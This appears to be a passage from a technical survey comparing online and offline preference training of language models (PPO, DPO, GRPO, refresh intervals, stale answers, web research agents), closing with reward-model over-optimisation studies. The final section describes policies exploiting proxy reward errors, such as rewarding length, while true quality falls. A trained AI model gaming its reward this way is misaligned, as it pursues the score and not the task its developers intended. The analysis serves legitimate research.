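The BBH score for DPO, for example, is 2 × 50.9 − 50.5 = 51.3. With reward models of the same size as the policy, PPO scored 2.5 points higher than DPO on GSM8K and 0.3 lower on BBH. With the larger reward model, PPO's lead on GSM8K grew to 7.5 points, but its deficit on BBH also grew, to 1.5 points. No method changed BBH by more than two points from its starting score.

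Even the GSM8K lead is uncertain. Every GSM8K score that Ivison and colleagues report to one decimal place is a multiple of 0.5. The full test of 1,319 questions would almost never produce that pattern, but a 200-question test always would, so they probably used a sample of 200. In that case, PPO's 2.5-point lead amounts to five questions. The standard error of a single score near 50% would be about 3.5 points, so a gap this small could be chance. The 7.5-point (15-question) lead with the larger reward model is more convincing.

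### Why BBH stayed the same

Ivison and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question from the fine-tuned model and used a reward model to pick the best, with no further training. With the 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, this raised GSM8K from 46.0 to 67.0 and BBH from 49.5 to 59.9. The fine-tuned model could therefore produce better BBH answers than it usually did, and the reward model could pick them out, but PPO training with the same reward model raised BBH only to 49.8.

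A plausible reason is that choosing among 16 answers applies the reward model to answers to the BBH questions themselves, while PPO applied it to answers to UltraFeedback's general requests and relied on the improvement carrying over to BBH. Choosing among 16 answers also takes more computing at test time, because the PPO model writes only one answer per question.

A weak reward model is another obstacle. The 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback picked answers that scored 60.5 on GSM8K but only 50.0 on BBH. It distinguished good arithmetic from bad but helped very little with BBH's puzzles. Adding preference data from five other sources, including step-by-step mathematics, raised its BBH score to 54.3.

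Ivison and colleagues suggest that PPO's lead in reasoning also comes from encouraging models to work step by step. On mathematics or reasoning questions, their PPO models were far more likely than their DPO models to write out intermediate steps, even without worked examples in the prompt. Writing out the steps would help a model that would otherwise guess the answer immediately.

The benchmark scores don't give this explanation much support. The prompts for both tests included worked examples, eight for GSM8K and three for BBH, so the DPO models also had a pattern to copy. BBH questions often need several steps too, but PPO scored no better than DPO on them. A more direct test would compare accuracy only on questions where both models wrote out their working. If PPO still led, it would have improved the steps themselves, not just how often the model wrote them out.

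### Better reward models and closer prompts

Most of PPO's improvement on GSM8K came from changes that require the policy to generate new answers. Switching from a 13-billion-parameter reward model to a 70-billion-parameter one and weakening the KL penalty raised the score from 53.0 to 58.0, with the same UltraFeedback pairs and prompts.

More preference data did not have the same effect. Ivison and colleagues trained new reward models on a mixture of about 260,000 pairs, over four times as many as in UltraFeedback alone. The 13-billion-parameter reward model's score on RewardBench, which tests how well reward models rank pairs of answers, rose from 61.0 to 79.8. But the policy trained with it scored 51.0 on GSM8K, 2.0 points lower than with the original reward model. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the mixture lowered the policy's GSM8K score from 58.0 to 51.5. A reward model's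 ranking accuracy therefore doesn't reliably predict how useful it will be in PPO.

The best result, 62%, came from PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set. The reward model scored the answers, so the run didn't use the known solutions or need new preference labels. DPO could not use these prompts until someone had produced and ranked answers to them. PPO therefore has a practical advantage for a team with a narrow target and plenty of unlabelled questions.

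The advantage depends on the reward model. The 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse GSM8K results with maths prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts, probably because its scores were unreliable on unfamiliar questions. When Ivison and colleagues mixed maths and code prompts into a general training run, keeping the total number of prompts the same, the GSM8K score rose from 53.0 to 54.5 with the small reward model and fell from 58.0 to 56.5 with the large one.

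They also repeated the comparison with Llama 3 8B, a stronger starting model that scored 58.6 on reasoning before preference training. DPO lowered the score to 56.2, and PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model lowered it to 57.0. PPO with the 70-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 60.8, but adding maths and code prompts to that run cut it to 40.6, 18 points below the starting model. The paper's text says that DPO did better than PPO in these experiments, but the published scores show the reverse, both for reasoning and overall.

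Training for longer can also undo the gain. With the 70-billion-parameter reward model, the 13-billion-parameter policy's GSM8K accuracy peaked after one pass through the prompts and then fell. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges chat answers, kept rising, so the chat score alone would not have revealed the decline in mathematics.

### Training against known answers

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B Chat with a verifiable reward. In each round, the model wrote 30 solutions to every problem in the GSM8K training set. A program checked the final answers and formed up to ten pairs per problem, each with a correct solution as the chosen response and a wrong one as the rejected response. This produced 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. Human-written solutions provided the correct example for problems the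 model never solved.

The team trained on these pairs with the DPO loss plus a term that rewards the model directly for giving the correct solution a high probability:

L = L_DPO − α · log π(chosen) / length of the chosen solution

They used α = 1. After each round, the updated model became both the writer of the next solutions and the new reference model.

| Training of Llama 2 70B Chat | GSM8K |
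|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Ordinary DPO on the first round's pairs | 61.8% |
| Fine-tuning on human-written solutions | 63.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO with the extra term, one round | 73.1% |
| The same, with twice as many pairs | 74.8% |
| Two rounds | 78.0% |
| Three rounds | 81.1% |
| Four rounds | 81.6% |

Four rounds of training raised accuracy by 26.0 points, but 17.5 of those came from the first round, which used only solutions from the starting model. A team could generate and check all of those solutions before training, so the first round is offline training on data well matched to the model. The next three rounds, which used solutions from the updated models, added 8.5 points.

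To check whether later rounds helped only by supplying more data, Pang and colleagues doubled the number of pairs in the first round. Accuracy rose by 1.7 points, compared with 4.9 from a second round. The 3.2-point difference is a rough estimate of the gain from generating new solutions. It may be too high, because the second round also reset the reference model, letting the policy move further from where it started. Training would also have covered only about two thirds of the doubled dataset if the team kept its limit of 5,000 updates of 16 pairs per round.

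The extra loss term improved accuracy more than the later rounds did, raising it from 61.8% to 73.1% on the same first-round pairs. During training, correct solutions became less likely under ordinary DPO but more likely with the extra term. Including wrong solutions in the preference pairs also helped. Fine-tuning on correct solutions alone reached 65.2% and raised the probability of wrong solutions almost as much as that of correct ones.

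*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports 83.9% on GSM8K after iterative DPO with a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, but found that adding the term lowered accuracy. This happened even though the term kept correct solutions more likely, with an average log-probability of −126 instead of −166 partway through the third round. The paper suggests that the term helps mainly when the starting model has had too little fine-tuning. That may be only part of the explanation, because ordinary DPO reached only 60.3% for Pang and colleagues even after they fine-tuned on the correct solutions.

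### Online and offline arms in DeepSeekMath

*DeepSeekMath* reports a cleaner test of sampling on GSM8K. The experiment used a 1.3-billion-parameter model and rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which the model writes solutions, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model learns to imitate the rest. The starting model wrote all the solutions in the offline arm, while the current policy wrote them during training in the online arm. Both arms used the same questions, check and type of loss.

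The two arms performed about equally early in training, while the policy was still close to the starting model. The online arm then moved clearly ahead on both GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. The paper shows the results only as curves, without exact figures for the gap.

GRPO did even better than online rejection sampling in the same experiment. Unlike rejection sampling, it also learns from wrong solutions, and its rewards came from a reward model trained on automatic correctness checks. Both methods trained on the policy's own solutions, so the gap between them reflects the loss and the form of the reward.

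For the main 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO raised GSM8K from 82.9% to 88.2% and MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%. Training used about 144,000 questions related to these two benchmarks, with 64 sampled solutions per question. Scores also rose on two Chinese mathematics tests that weren't part of this stage, from 73.2% to 79.6% and from 84.6% to 88.8%, so the improvement extended beyond the training questions, but only within mathematics.

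*DeepSeekMath* also sampled many solutions per problem and measured whether the most common answer was correct and whether any answer was correct. GRPO improved the first measure but not the second. If a model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, at least one of 32 attempts is almost certain to be correct, so raising the success rate to 80% would barely change the second measure. However, a user who asks once would be much more likely to get a correct answer.

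The result suggests that online training mostly made the model more reliable at giving answers it could already produce. Pang and colleagues' majority-vote results only partly support this. Before training, taking the most common of 32 answers raised their model's accuracy from 55.6% to 70.7%, close to the 73.1% that a single answer achieved after one round of training. But after four rounds, a single answer was correct 81.6% of the time, so training had done much more than teach the model to give the answer that was most common before training.

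### Sampling, checking and matched prompts

A rise in GSM8K scores after reinforcement learning often combines several effects. The Tülu 3 recipe, for example, consists of supervised fine-tuning, then DPO with pairs that include the model's own answers, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). Ai2 reused all three stages for OLMo 2. According to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reran Ai2's published training commands, the policy in the last stage answered GSM8K and MATH problems, along with instructions whose requirements a program could check. Each answer received the checker's score, or zero if it didn't end properly.

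In that stage, the policy generates fresh answers, an exact check replaces a learned reward model, and the training problems resemble the test. The increase from the previous stage doesn't show how much each of these contributed, but other experiments give evidence on two of them. In its rejection sampling comparison, *DeepSeekMath* changes only the source of the answers and finds that fresh ones help. Ivison and colleagues reached 62% with GSM8K training prompts and 58% with UltraFeedback prompts, which suggests that training problems similar to the test help even with a learned reward model.

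The benefit of exact checking is harder to isolate, because that would require two online runs with the same policy, problems and loss, one scored by a reward model and the other by the known answers. Comparing the 62% from Ivison and colleagues with the 81.6% from Pang and colleagues doesn't isolate it, because the second model was over five times as large and was trained with a different loss. The models were also prompted differently, with eight worked examples in one study and none in the other.

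The large gains from verifiable rewards on GSM8K don't apply to a company that wants more helpful customer emails, because it has no program to check whether an email is correct. It should expect a gain closer to the 2.5-point difference between PPO and DPO on UltraFeedback, though better reward models or more relevant prompts might increase it.

### Stronger models

Olmo 3 Think, Ai2's 2025 reasoning model, writes out long reasoning before it answers. Ai2 trained it through the same sequence of stages as Tülu 3. The final stage used a version of GRPO without a KL penalty on about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. Programs checked most kinds of answers, and a language model judged the chat. Ettinger and colleagues report scores after every stage. The last column shows scores for Olmo 3.1, which continued the 32-billion-parameter model's reinforcement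 learning from 750 steps to 2,300.

| Test and model size | Fine-tuning | Offline DPO | Online RL | Longer online RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, 7 billion | 84.1 | 83.7 | 86.6 | – |
| BBH, 32 billion | 88.8 | 89.1 | 89.8 | 88.6 |
| MATH, 7 billion | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | – |
| MATH, 32 billion | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| ZebraLogic, 7 billion | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 | – |
| ZebraLogic, 32 billion | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
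| AIME 2025, 7 billion | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | – |
| AIME 2025, 32 billion | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |

Online training clearly improved BBH at 7 billion parameters, unlike PPO on Tülu 2. The gain was 2.9 points, while scores typically vary by about 0.4 points between evaluation runs, and the four training domains did not include BBH-style puzzles. At 32 billion parameters, the first 750 steps added 0.7 points, but the longer run then lost 1.2, so the gain did not last.

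Most of the progress on BBH had come before online training began. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model scored 88.8 after supervised fine-tuning alone, whereas the finished OLMo 2 model of the same size scored 65.6. Olmo 3 had a better base model and learned from long worked solutions by other models, including DeepSeek R1. R1 learned largely through online reinforcement learning, so a new model that imitates its solutions can gain some of the benefit of online training without doing any sampling itself.

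The online stage can help more on harder tests. The longer run raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 70.7 after DPO to 78.1 on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, and from 74.5 to 80.1 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles. Its MATH score barely changed because it was already above 95. On BBH and MATH alone, reinforcement learning would appear to have done almost nothing for the larger model.

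Offline DPO also helped reasoning more here than in the Tülu 2 experiments. At 32 billion parameters, it added 4.5 points on AIME 2025, compared with 1.8 from the first 750 steps of reinforcement learning. The preferred answers came from Qwen 3 32B. Further fine-tuning on those answers alone made Olmo worse, but pairing them with much weaker answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter model made them useful. Ettinger and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after fine-tuning.

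These figures come from successive stages with different prompts and rewards, so they don't show what online training would achieve in place of offline DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues compare the two more directly and find that online DPO outperforms offline DPO on Math500, a selection of MATH problems. Implementation also affects the results. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that on GSM8K, on-policy GRPO became more stable and reached 50% once the program ignored problems where every sampled answer got the same reward.

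Contamination can make gains on these benchmarks look larger or easier to obtain than they are. Ettinger and colleagues cite studies in which rewards unrelated to correctness worked as well as real ones after test questions had leaked into a model's earlier training data. In other studies, fixing the format of the prompt improved scores more than reinforcement learning did. GSM8K is especially exposed to both problems because it is old, public and widely copied.

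*Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) calls online training the standard approach for large reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, while noting that offline reinforcement learning is faster, uses less memory and is more stable. The evidence for choosing online training comes mainly from difficult problems with checkable answers.

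## How fresh do the model's own answers have to be?

The answers can come from a slightly older version of the model. When training with DPO on mathematics, switching to the latest version every 100 updates can work as well as switching after every update. Chat needs a shorter interval, and PPO and GRPO usually need either fresher answers than DPO does or a correction for old ones.

An answer's staleness is the number of updates the policy has had since the version that generated it. If a run refreshes the model that generates answers every s updates, staleness rises from 0 to s − 1 and then drops back to 0. At s = 100, the average answer is about 50 updates old.

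### From offline to online in one experiment

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta varied s while keeping the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the source of the labels the same. For mathematics, they trained on more than 250,000 problems from the NuminaMath collection and used a program to check the final answers. The scores below are average accuracy over 50 attempts at each test problem. AMC23 comes from an American school competition.

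| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO, s = 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO produced a little over half of the total gain on Math500, and refreshing the answers produced the rest. The Math500 scores in the last four rows differ by less than two points, and each has a standard error of a little over one point, so they show no clear advantage for s = 1 over s = 100.

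The gap between offline and online DPO may not be entirely due to fresh answers. The semi-online and online DPO runs also updated the reference model, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. The offline run kept the reference model fixed. GRPO did reach 58.1 with a fixed reference model, but with a much weaker KL penalty.

The chat experiment avoids this problem because every run kept the reference model fixed. It used 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, and an existing reward model scored the answers. Two versions of GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those of a baseline model on the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard benchmarks.

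| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, s = 1 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

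The paper swaps the headings of its two middle columns of scores, but a later table repeats some of those scores under the correct headings.

On three of the four measures, s = 10 kept 93% to 97% of online DPO's lead over offline DPO. On Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, it kept only 39%, while s = 5 kept 95%. Because each setting had only one training run, the 39% could be due to chance, but it is still a reason to prefer the shorter interval for chat.

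Lanchantin and colleagues found chat training too unstable at s = 100, meaning 100 updates between refreshes. At 32 prompts per update, training would go through the 1,000 prompts about three times before each refresh. The chat runs also used a weaker penalty than the mathematics runs (β = 0.01 compared with 0.1). This lets the policy move further in the same number of updates, so an answer generated a given number of updates ago may be less like what the policy would write now.

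Changing the loss made less difference than refreshing the answers. In the maths runs, Lanchantin and colleagues tried pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one, combining the DPO and GRPO losses, and adding the extra term that Pang and colleagues had found useful. None of these substantially improved the results. GRPO's group size did matter. Its Math500 score was 55.7 with four answers per problem, 58.1 with eight and 57.6 with twelve.

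The offline runs had better data than many offline projects do, because the starting model wrote all the answers and they were judged by the same checker or reward model used in the online runs. The gap therefore measures only the benefit of refreshing the answers during training. A team using a public dataset written by other models may face a second gap. It could narrow that gap without an online system by sampling and scoring one batch of its starting model's answers before training.

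Fresh answers mainly improved the kind of task the model trained on. Online DPO on chat alone lowered Math500 from 47.4 to 35.0, and online DPO on mathematics alone raised AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4o, only from 32.0 to 36.2. Training on both kinds of prompt together raised Math500 to 57.3 and AlpacaEval to 65.6.

### Why slightly old answers save time

Suppose one group of GPUs takes 60 seconds to generate a batch of answers and another takes 40 seconds to train on it. If each batch must come from the newest policy, the groups have to take turns, and every update takes 100 seconds. In asynchronous training, the first group generates the next batch while the second trains on the previous one. Each update then takes 60 seconds, but the answers come from a policy that is one update behind.

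*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this arrangement with online DPO. A chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers whether it trained synchronously or asynchronously, but asynchronous training took 38% less time. On GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 52.2% after 218 minutes of synchronous training and 52.6% after 129 minutes of asynchronous training.

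The chatbot result is the clearest evidence of the time saved, because both runs used the same fast software to generate answers. In a summarisation test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, asynchronous training was 25% faster, but the synchronous run generated its answers with a slower training library. The 25% therefore reflects both faster software and the overlap of generation with training.

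Generating answers and training at the same time saves the most time when the two steps take about equally long. In the summarisation test, training took twice as long as generation, so the GPU that generated answers was idle half the time. Noukhovitch and colleagues used the idle time to generate four answers per prompt instead of two, and paired the best with the worst. This let them halve the number of updates and reach the same win rate 2.5 times as fast as synchronous training, though the policy drifted further from the reference model.

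Long answers add another delay because a synchronous run has to wait for the slowest answer in each batch, while an asynchronous run can train on those that are ready. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the staleness that builds up while the model writes an answer from what builds up while the finished answer waits for training. A single long answer can span several versions of the policy. In the paper's experiments, Qwen3-8B learned more slowly early in the run when older answers were allowed into training.

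Training systems now have an adjustable limit on how old the model's answers can be. In *Relax* (2026), the GPUs that generate answers pause when they fall too many model versions behind the trainer, and changing that one limit moves the system between synchronous and fully asynchronous training. The example in NVIDIA's *Train with Async GRPO* allows answers to be one training step old and requires a correction for the difference between the old and new policies.

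Writing answers in larger batches can also save time, even without overlapping the two jobs. In the Tülu 2 comparison of PPO and DPO described earlier, writing answers took more than 95% of PPO's training time. The researchers tried writing answers to 512 prompts at once instead of 64, while still using 64 for each update, so the last update on each batch used answers the model had written seven updates earlier.

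| Prompts per batch | Answers per prompt | Training time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 60 hours | 61.7 |
| 512 | 1 | 12 hours | 61.1 |
| 512 | 2 | 16 hours | 61.1 |
| 256 | 4 | 32 hours | 61.4 |

The fastest run cut training time by 80% and scored 0.6 points lower. DPO averaged 61.0 on the same preference data, so the drop erased most of PPO's lead in this comparison. But the standard PPO setup scored 62.2 elsewhere in the same paper, which suggests that the 0.6 points could be ordinary variation between runs.

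The larger batches made training very unstable at first because the program calculated token probabilities and value predictions only once per batch. As a result, the value model learned too slowly to give the policy reliable advantages. Recalculating the probabilities and value predictions before each update fixed the instability.

### Which methods tolerate older answers

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested greater staleness by having the policy write enough answers for 1 to 64 updates at a time. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts and used a larger reward model to represent the true preferences. PPO did best with fresh answers and almost as well when they were refreshed every two updates, but its win rate fell as the interval grew. Stale answers affected online DPO much less, and it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount with 64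 updates between refreshes.

Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that contrasting a good answer with a bad one helps DPO tolerate stale answers. DPO's loss also has no ratio between the old and new policies, but that doesn't fully explain the tolerance. Fine-tuning on the better of two sampled answers avoids the ratio too, and its results got worse as the answers became staler.

For PPO, older answers mainly slowed learning. Checkpoints from fresh and stale runs fell on roughly the same curve of win rate against KL divergence, but the stale runs had not moved as far along it. More updates might therefore recover some of the loss, but they would use up some of the time saved.

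Larger policies held up better at longer intervals. With online DPO, the 410-million-parameter policy did much worse at some of the longer intervals, while the 2.8-billion-parameter policy stayed close to its best result even at an interval of 64. Using a larger reward model didn't have this effect. These results fit Tang and colleagues' finding that shuffling online data a little did no harm but shuffling it thoroughly did.

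### How stale answers damage training

As the policy moves away from the version that wrote the answers, more token ratios in PPO and GRPO fall outside the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. Clipping then removes many tokens from the update, so the policy learns less from each answer.

Loosening the clip creates a different problem. If the policy makes every token in a 200-token answer just 2% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 52 times as likely. A method that weights answers by this ratio can let a few of them dominate an update. The effective sample size measures how bad this is:

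effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Four answers have an effective sample size of 4 if their weights are equal, but only 1.6 if the weights are 10, 1, 1 and 1. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that a collapse in effective sample size reliably predicted noisier updates. Their method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, and training stayed stable with answers up to 128 steps old.

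Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, refreshed the model's answers only once every 1,024 updates. Accuracy stopped improving early with the usual clipping range. When they used a range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed, and they traced the collapse to particular tokens.

The collapse came from answers that had scored worse than the others in their group. GRPO makes such answers less likely, and over hundreds of updates it can make one of their tokens thousands of times less likely than when the model wrote it. The current policy would then almost never reach the tokens that follow. GRPO still trains on those later tokens because it checks only each token's own ratio, not how unlikely the preceding text has become. Removing the very unlikely tokens from training didn't prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens after them did.

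*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) also suggests that a minority of tokens may cause much of the loss in accuracy from stale answers. When the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16, accuracy fell for every algorithm tested, even though 80% to 95% of tokens still passed a test for being effectively on-policy.

PPO also has to deal with outdated estimates of how good each token was. *COPC* (2026) corrects both these estimates and the policy ratios. With these corrections, training stayed stable on answers 64 steps old and ran 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO. On search tasks, most of the other asynchronous methods the paper tested collapsed late in training.

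### The learning rate changes the limit

The safe interval between refreshes depends on the learning rate, because ten small updates may change a policy less than one large update. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, using plain GRPO on two small Llama 3.2 models. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, training was stable when refreshes came every 8 updates but collapsed when they came every 16. At half that learning rate, it was stable at 16 and collapsed at 32. The largest safe learning rate was therefore roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between refreshes.

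A short trial can make an unstable setting look safe, because unstable runs could improve before they failed and a lower learning rate could delay the failure. The failed runs collapsed after 32 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and after 320 at 10⁻⁷, whatever the refresh interval.

The numerical limit applies only to that setup. Lanchantin and colleagues trained on mathematics with s = 100 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The product of those two values is about 30 times the level at which these GRPO runs collapsed, but their run used DPO and optimiser settings chosen for stability. A team changing its refresh interval should retune the learning rate and test the combination for as long as it plans to train.

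### Four batches of answers instead of 1,024

Tian and colleagues used their diagnosis to make GRPO work with much older answers. Their method, μ-GRPO, allows ratios from 0 to 5 but drops a below-average answer from an update if any of its tokens has become extremely unlikely. They ran each method for 4,096 updates. Standard GRPO used a new batch of answers every 4 updates, or 1,024 batches in total, while μ-GRPO used only four. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

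| Starting model | GRPO, every 4 updates | GRPO, every 1,024 | μ-GRPO, every 1,024 | Training time, standard GRPO to μ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 | 22.7 to 18.6 hours |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 | 23.7 to 18.1 hours |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 | 20.5 to 12.4 hours |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 | 58.2 to 25.9 hours |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, distilled from DeepSeek R1 | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 | 61.9 to 51.3 hours |

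The long interval lowered scores by 4 to 9 points without the correction. With the correction, four of the five models did at least as well as under standard GRPO, and training was 1.53 times as fast on average. The exception, Qwen3 8B, lost 2.1 points but trained in less than half the time. In a programming test, μ-GRPO reached 38.6% accuracy in 45.7 hours, compared with 39.3% in 98.9 hours for standard GRPO.

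These scores may somewhat overstate every method's performance, because Tian and colleagues tested each run every 200 updates and reported the checkpoint with the best average on the same five tests. This can also hide a later decline. The small differences between standard GRPO and μ-GRPO are therefore less convincing than the large drops in score without the correction.

They also varied the number of batches while keeping the number of updates at 4,096. On Qwen2.5-Math 7B, μ-GRPO scored 45.7 with a single batch from the starting model, 46.1 with two, 48.0 with four and 47.3 with eight. Standard GRPO, which used 1,024 batches, also scored 47.3. A single batch therefore came within 1.6 points of standard GRPO, and four were enough to match it.

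Most of this work uses problems with checkable answers, but in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) designed a loss for learning from old answers and tested it on preference tuning as well as mathematics.

### Research agents trained on one round of attempts

Generating fresh attempts is especially slow and expensive for an agent that searches the web. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *OffSeeker* that 50 GRPO updates cost about $350 in search fees and took 20 to 30 minutes each, so they trained their main agent offline.

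Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 successful research sessions by other models. The fine-tuned model then attempted each task several times, and a stronger language model scored the attempts. They paired the two best attempts with the two worst to make about 21,000 preference pairs, then ran DPO on those pairs without collecting any more attempts.

| Test | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
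|---|---|---|
| GAIA, general assistant tasks | 47.6 | 51.5 |
| BrowseComp, facts that are hard to find online | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| BrowseComp in Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 |

DPO raised every score by only 1.0 to 3.9 points. Most of the agent's ability came from the fine-tuning data. WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning, did better on both versions of BrowseComp and on XBench-DeepSearch, and worse on the other three tests.

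Gains from online training vary widely between agents. WebSailor-v2, with 30 billion parameters, rose from 28.3 to 44.1 on the Chinese BrowseComp after reinforcement learning, while DeepDive-9B fell from 15.7 to 15.1. These systems also differ in data and size, so their results don't show how much online training would have added to OffSeeker. Measuring that would require a full online run from the same fine-tuned model.

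The offline method also had search costs, because the model had to search the web during the attempts used for DPO. Zhou and colleagues list its extra search cost as zero, but at their own estimates of 15 searches per task and $1 per 1,000 searches, 21,000 attempts would cost about $315. However, a team can save those attempts and reuse them in later experiments.

### Choosing a refresh interval

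For mathematics with checkable answers, a few batches of the model's own answers can provide most of the benefit of online training. DPO is the simplest choice, and refreshing the answers about every 100 updates is a reasonable starting point. GRPO can go much longer between refreshes, but only with a correction like Tian and colleagues'. The programming result suggests that the same approach works for code.

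For chat scored by a reward model, the evidence supports refreshing the model's answers every 5 to 10 updates with DPO. PPO is safest with answers no more than one or two updates old, though refreshing every eight updates may be worth a small loss in performance if generation takes most of the time. For web research, a single round of the agent's own attempts is a useful first step, but there isn't yet a good estimate of how much a second round would add.

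## How does each method fail, and can a mixture avoid both failures?

Online training can over-optimise by exploiting errors in the reward model, even though it uses fresh answers from the policy. Offline training can shift probability to answers that no label covers. Ultra-DPO combines human preference pairs with the policy's own answers. It did better than purely offline or purely online training in its developers' tests, but it can also collapse.

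### True quality against the training score

Tracking over-optimisation takes far more judgements than a team could afford to buy from people, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy against each proxy with PPO, without a KL penalty, and recorded the policy's scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

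The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, this formula fitted the gold score well:

gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The starting model scores zero. The constant a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors cancel the improvement. The gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is 1.79 at a KL of 20. The score returns to zero at a KL of 148, and beyond that the policy is worse than the starting model. If a better reward model lowers b to 0.3, the peak rises to 3.09 and moves to a KL of 106.

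Larger reward models lowered b in the experiments but hardly changed a. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training for one pass on four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, while four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion.

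In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score that policies had at a given KL. It only made training settle at a smaller KL, as stopping early would. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The fall in quality more likely comes from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data than from random noise in the proxy. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. If the proxy score were just the gold score plus noise, training would partly select answers whose scores were raised by noise, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would usually still rise.

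A flawed reward model doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks answers correctly, so selecting the highest-scoring ones does no harm. The errors matter when they favour the kind of answer that training moves towards.

New labels can delay the decline. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the reward model in k rounds would add b · d · log k to the final gold score, if a and b stayed the same. Going from one round to two would then add as much as going from two to four. They didn't test this, but the 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also describes gains that shrink from round to round.

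Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how far a policy can usefully move with a given amount of data. They found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to:

√( the smaller of K and log M )

K is the KL divergence allowed and M is the number of comparisons. Once K passes log M, allowing more divergence brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Going from 500 comparisons to 250,000 only doubles log M, and so raises the achievable gain by about 41%. The law closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, but their methods were choosing the best of several answers or reweighting the policy's probabilities, not PPO or DPO.

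### Offline training shows the same decline

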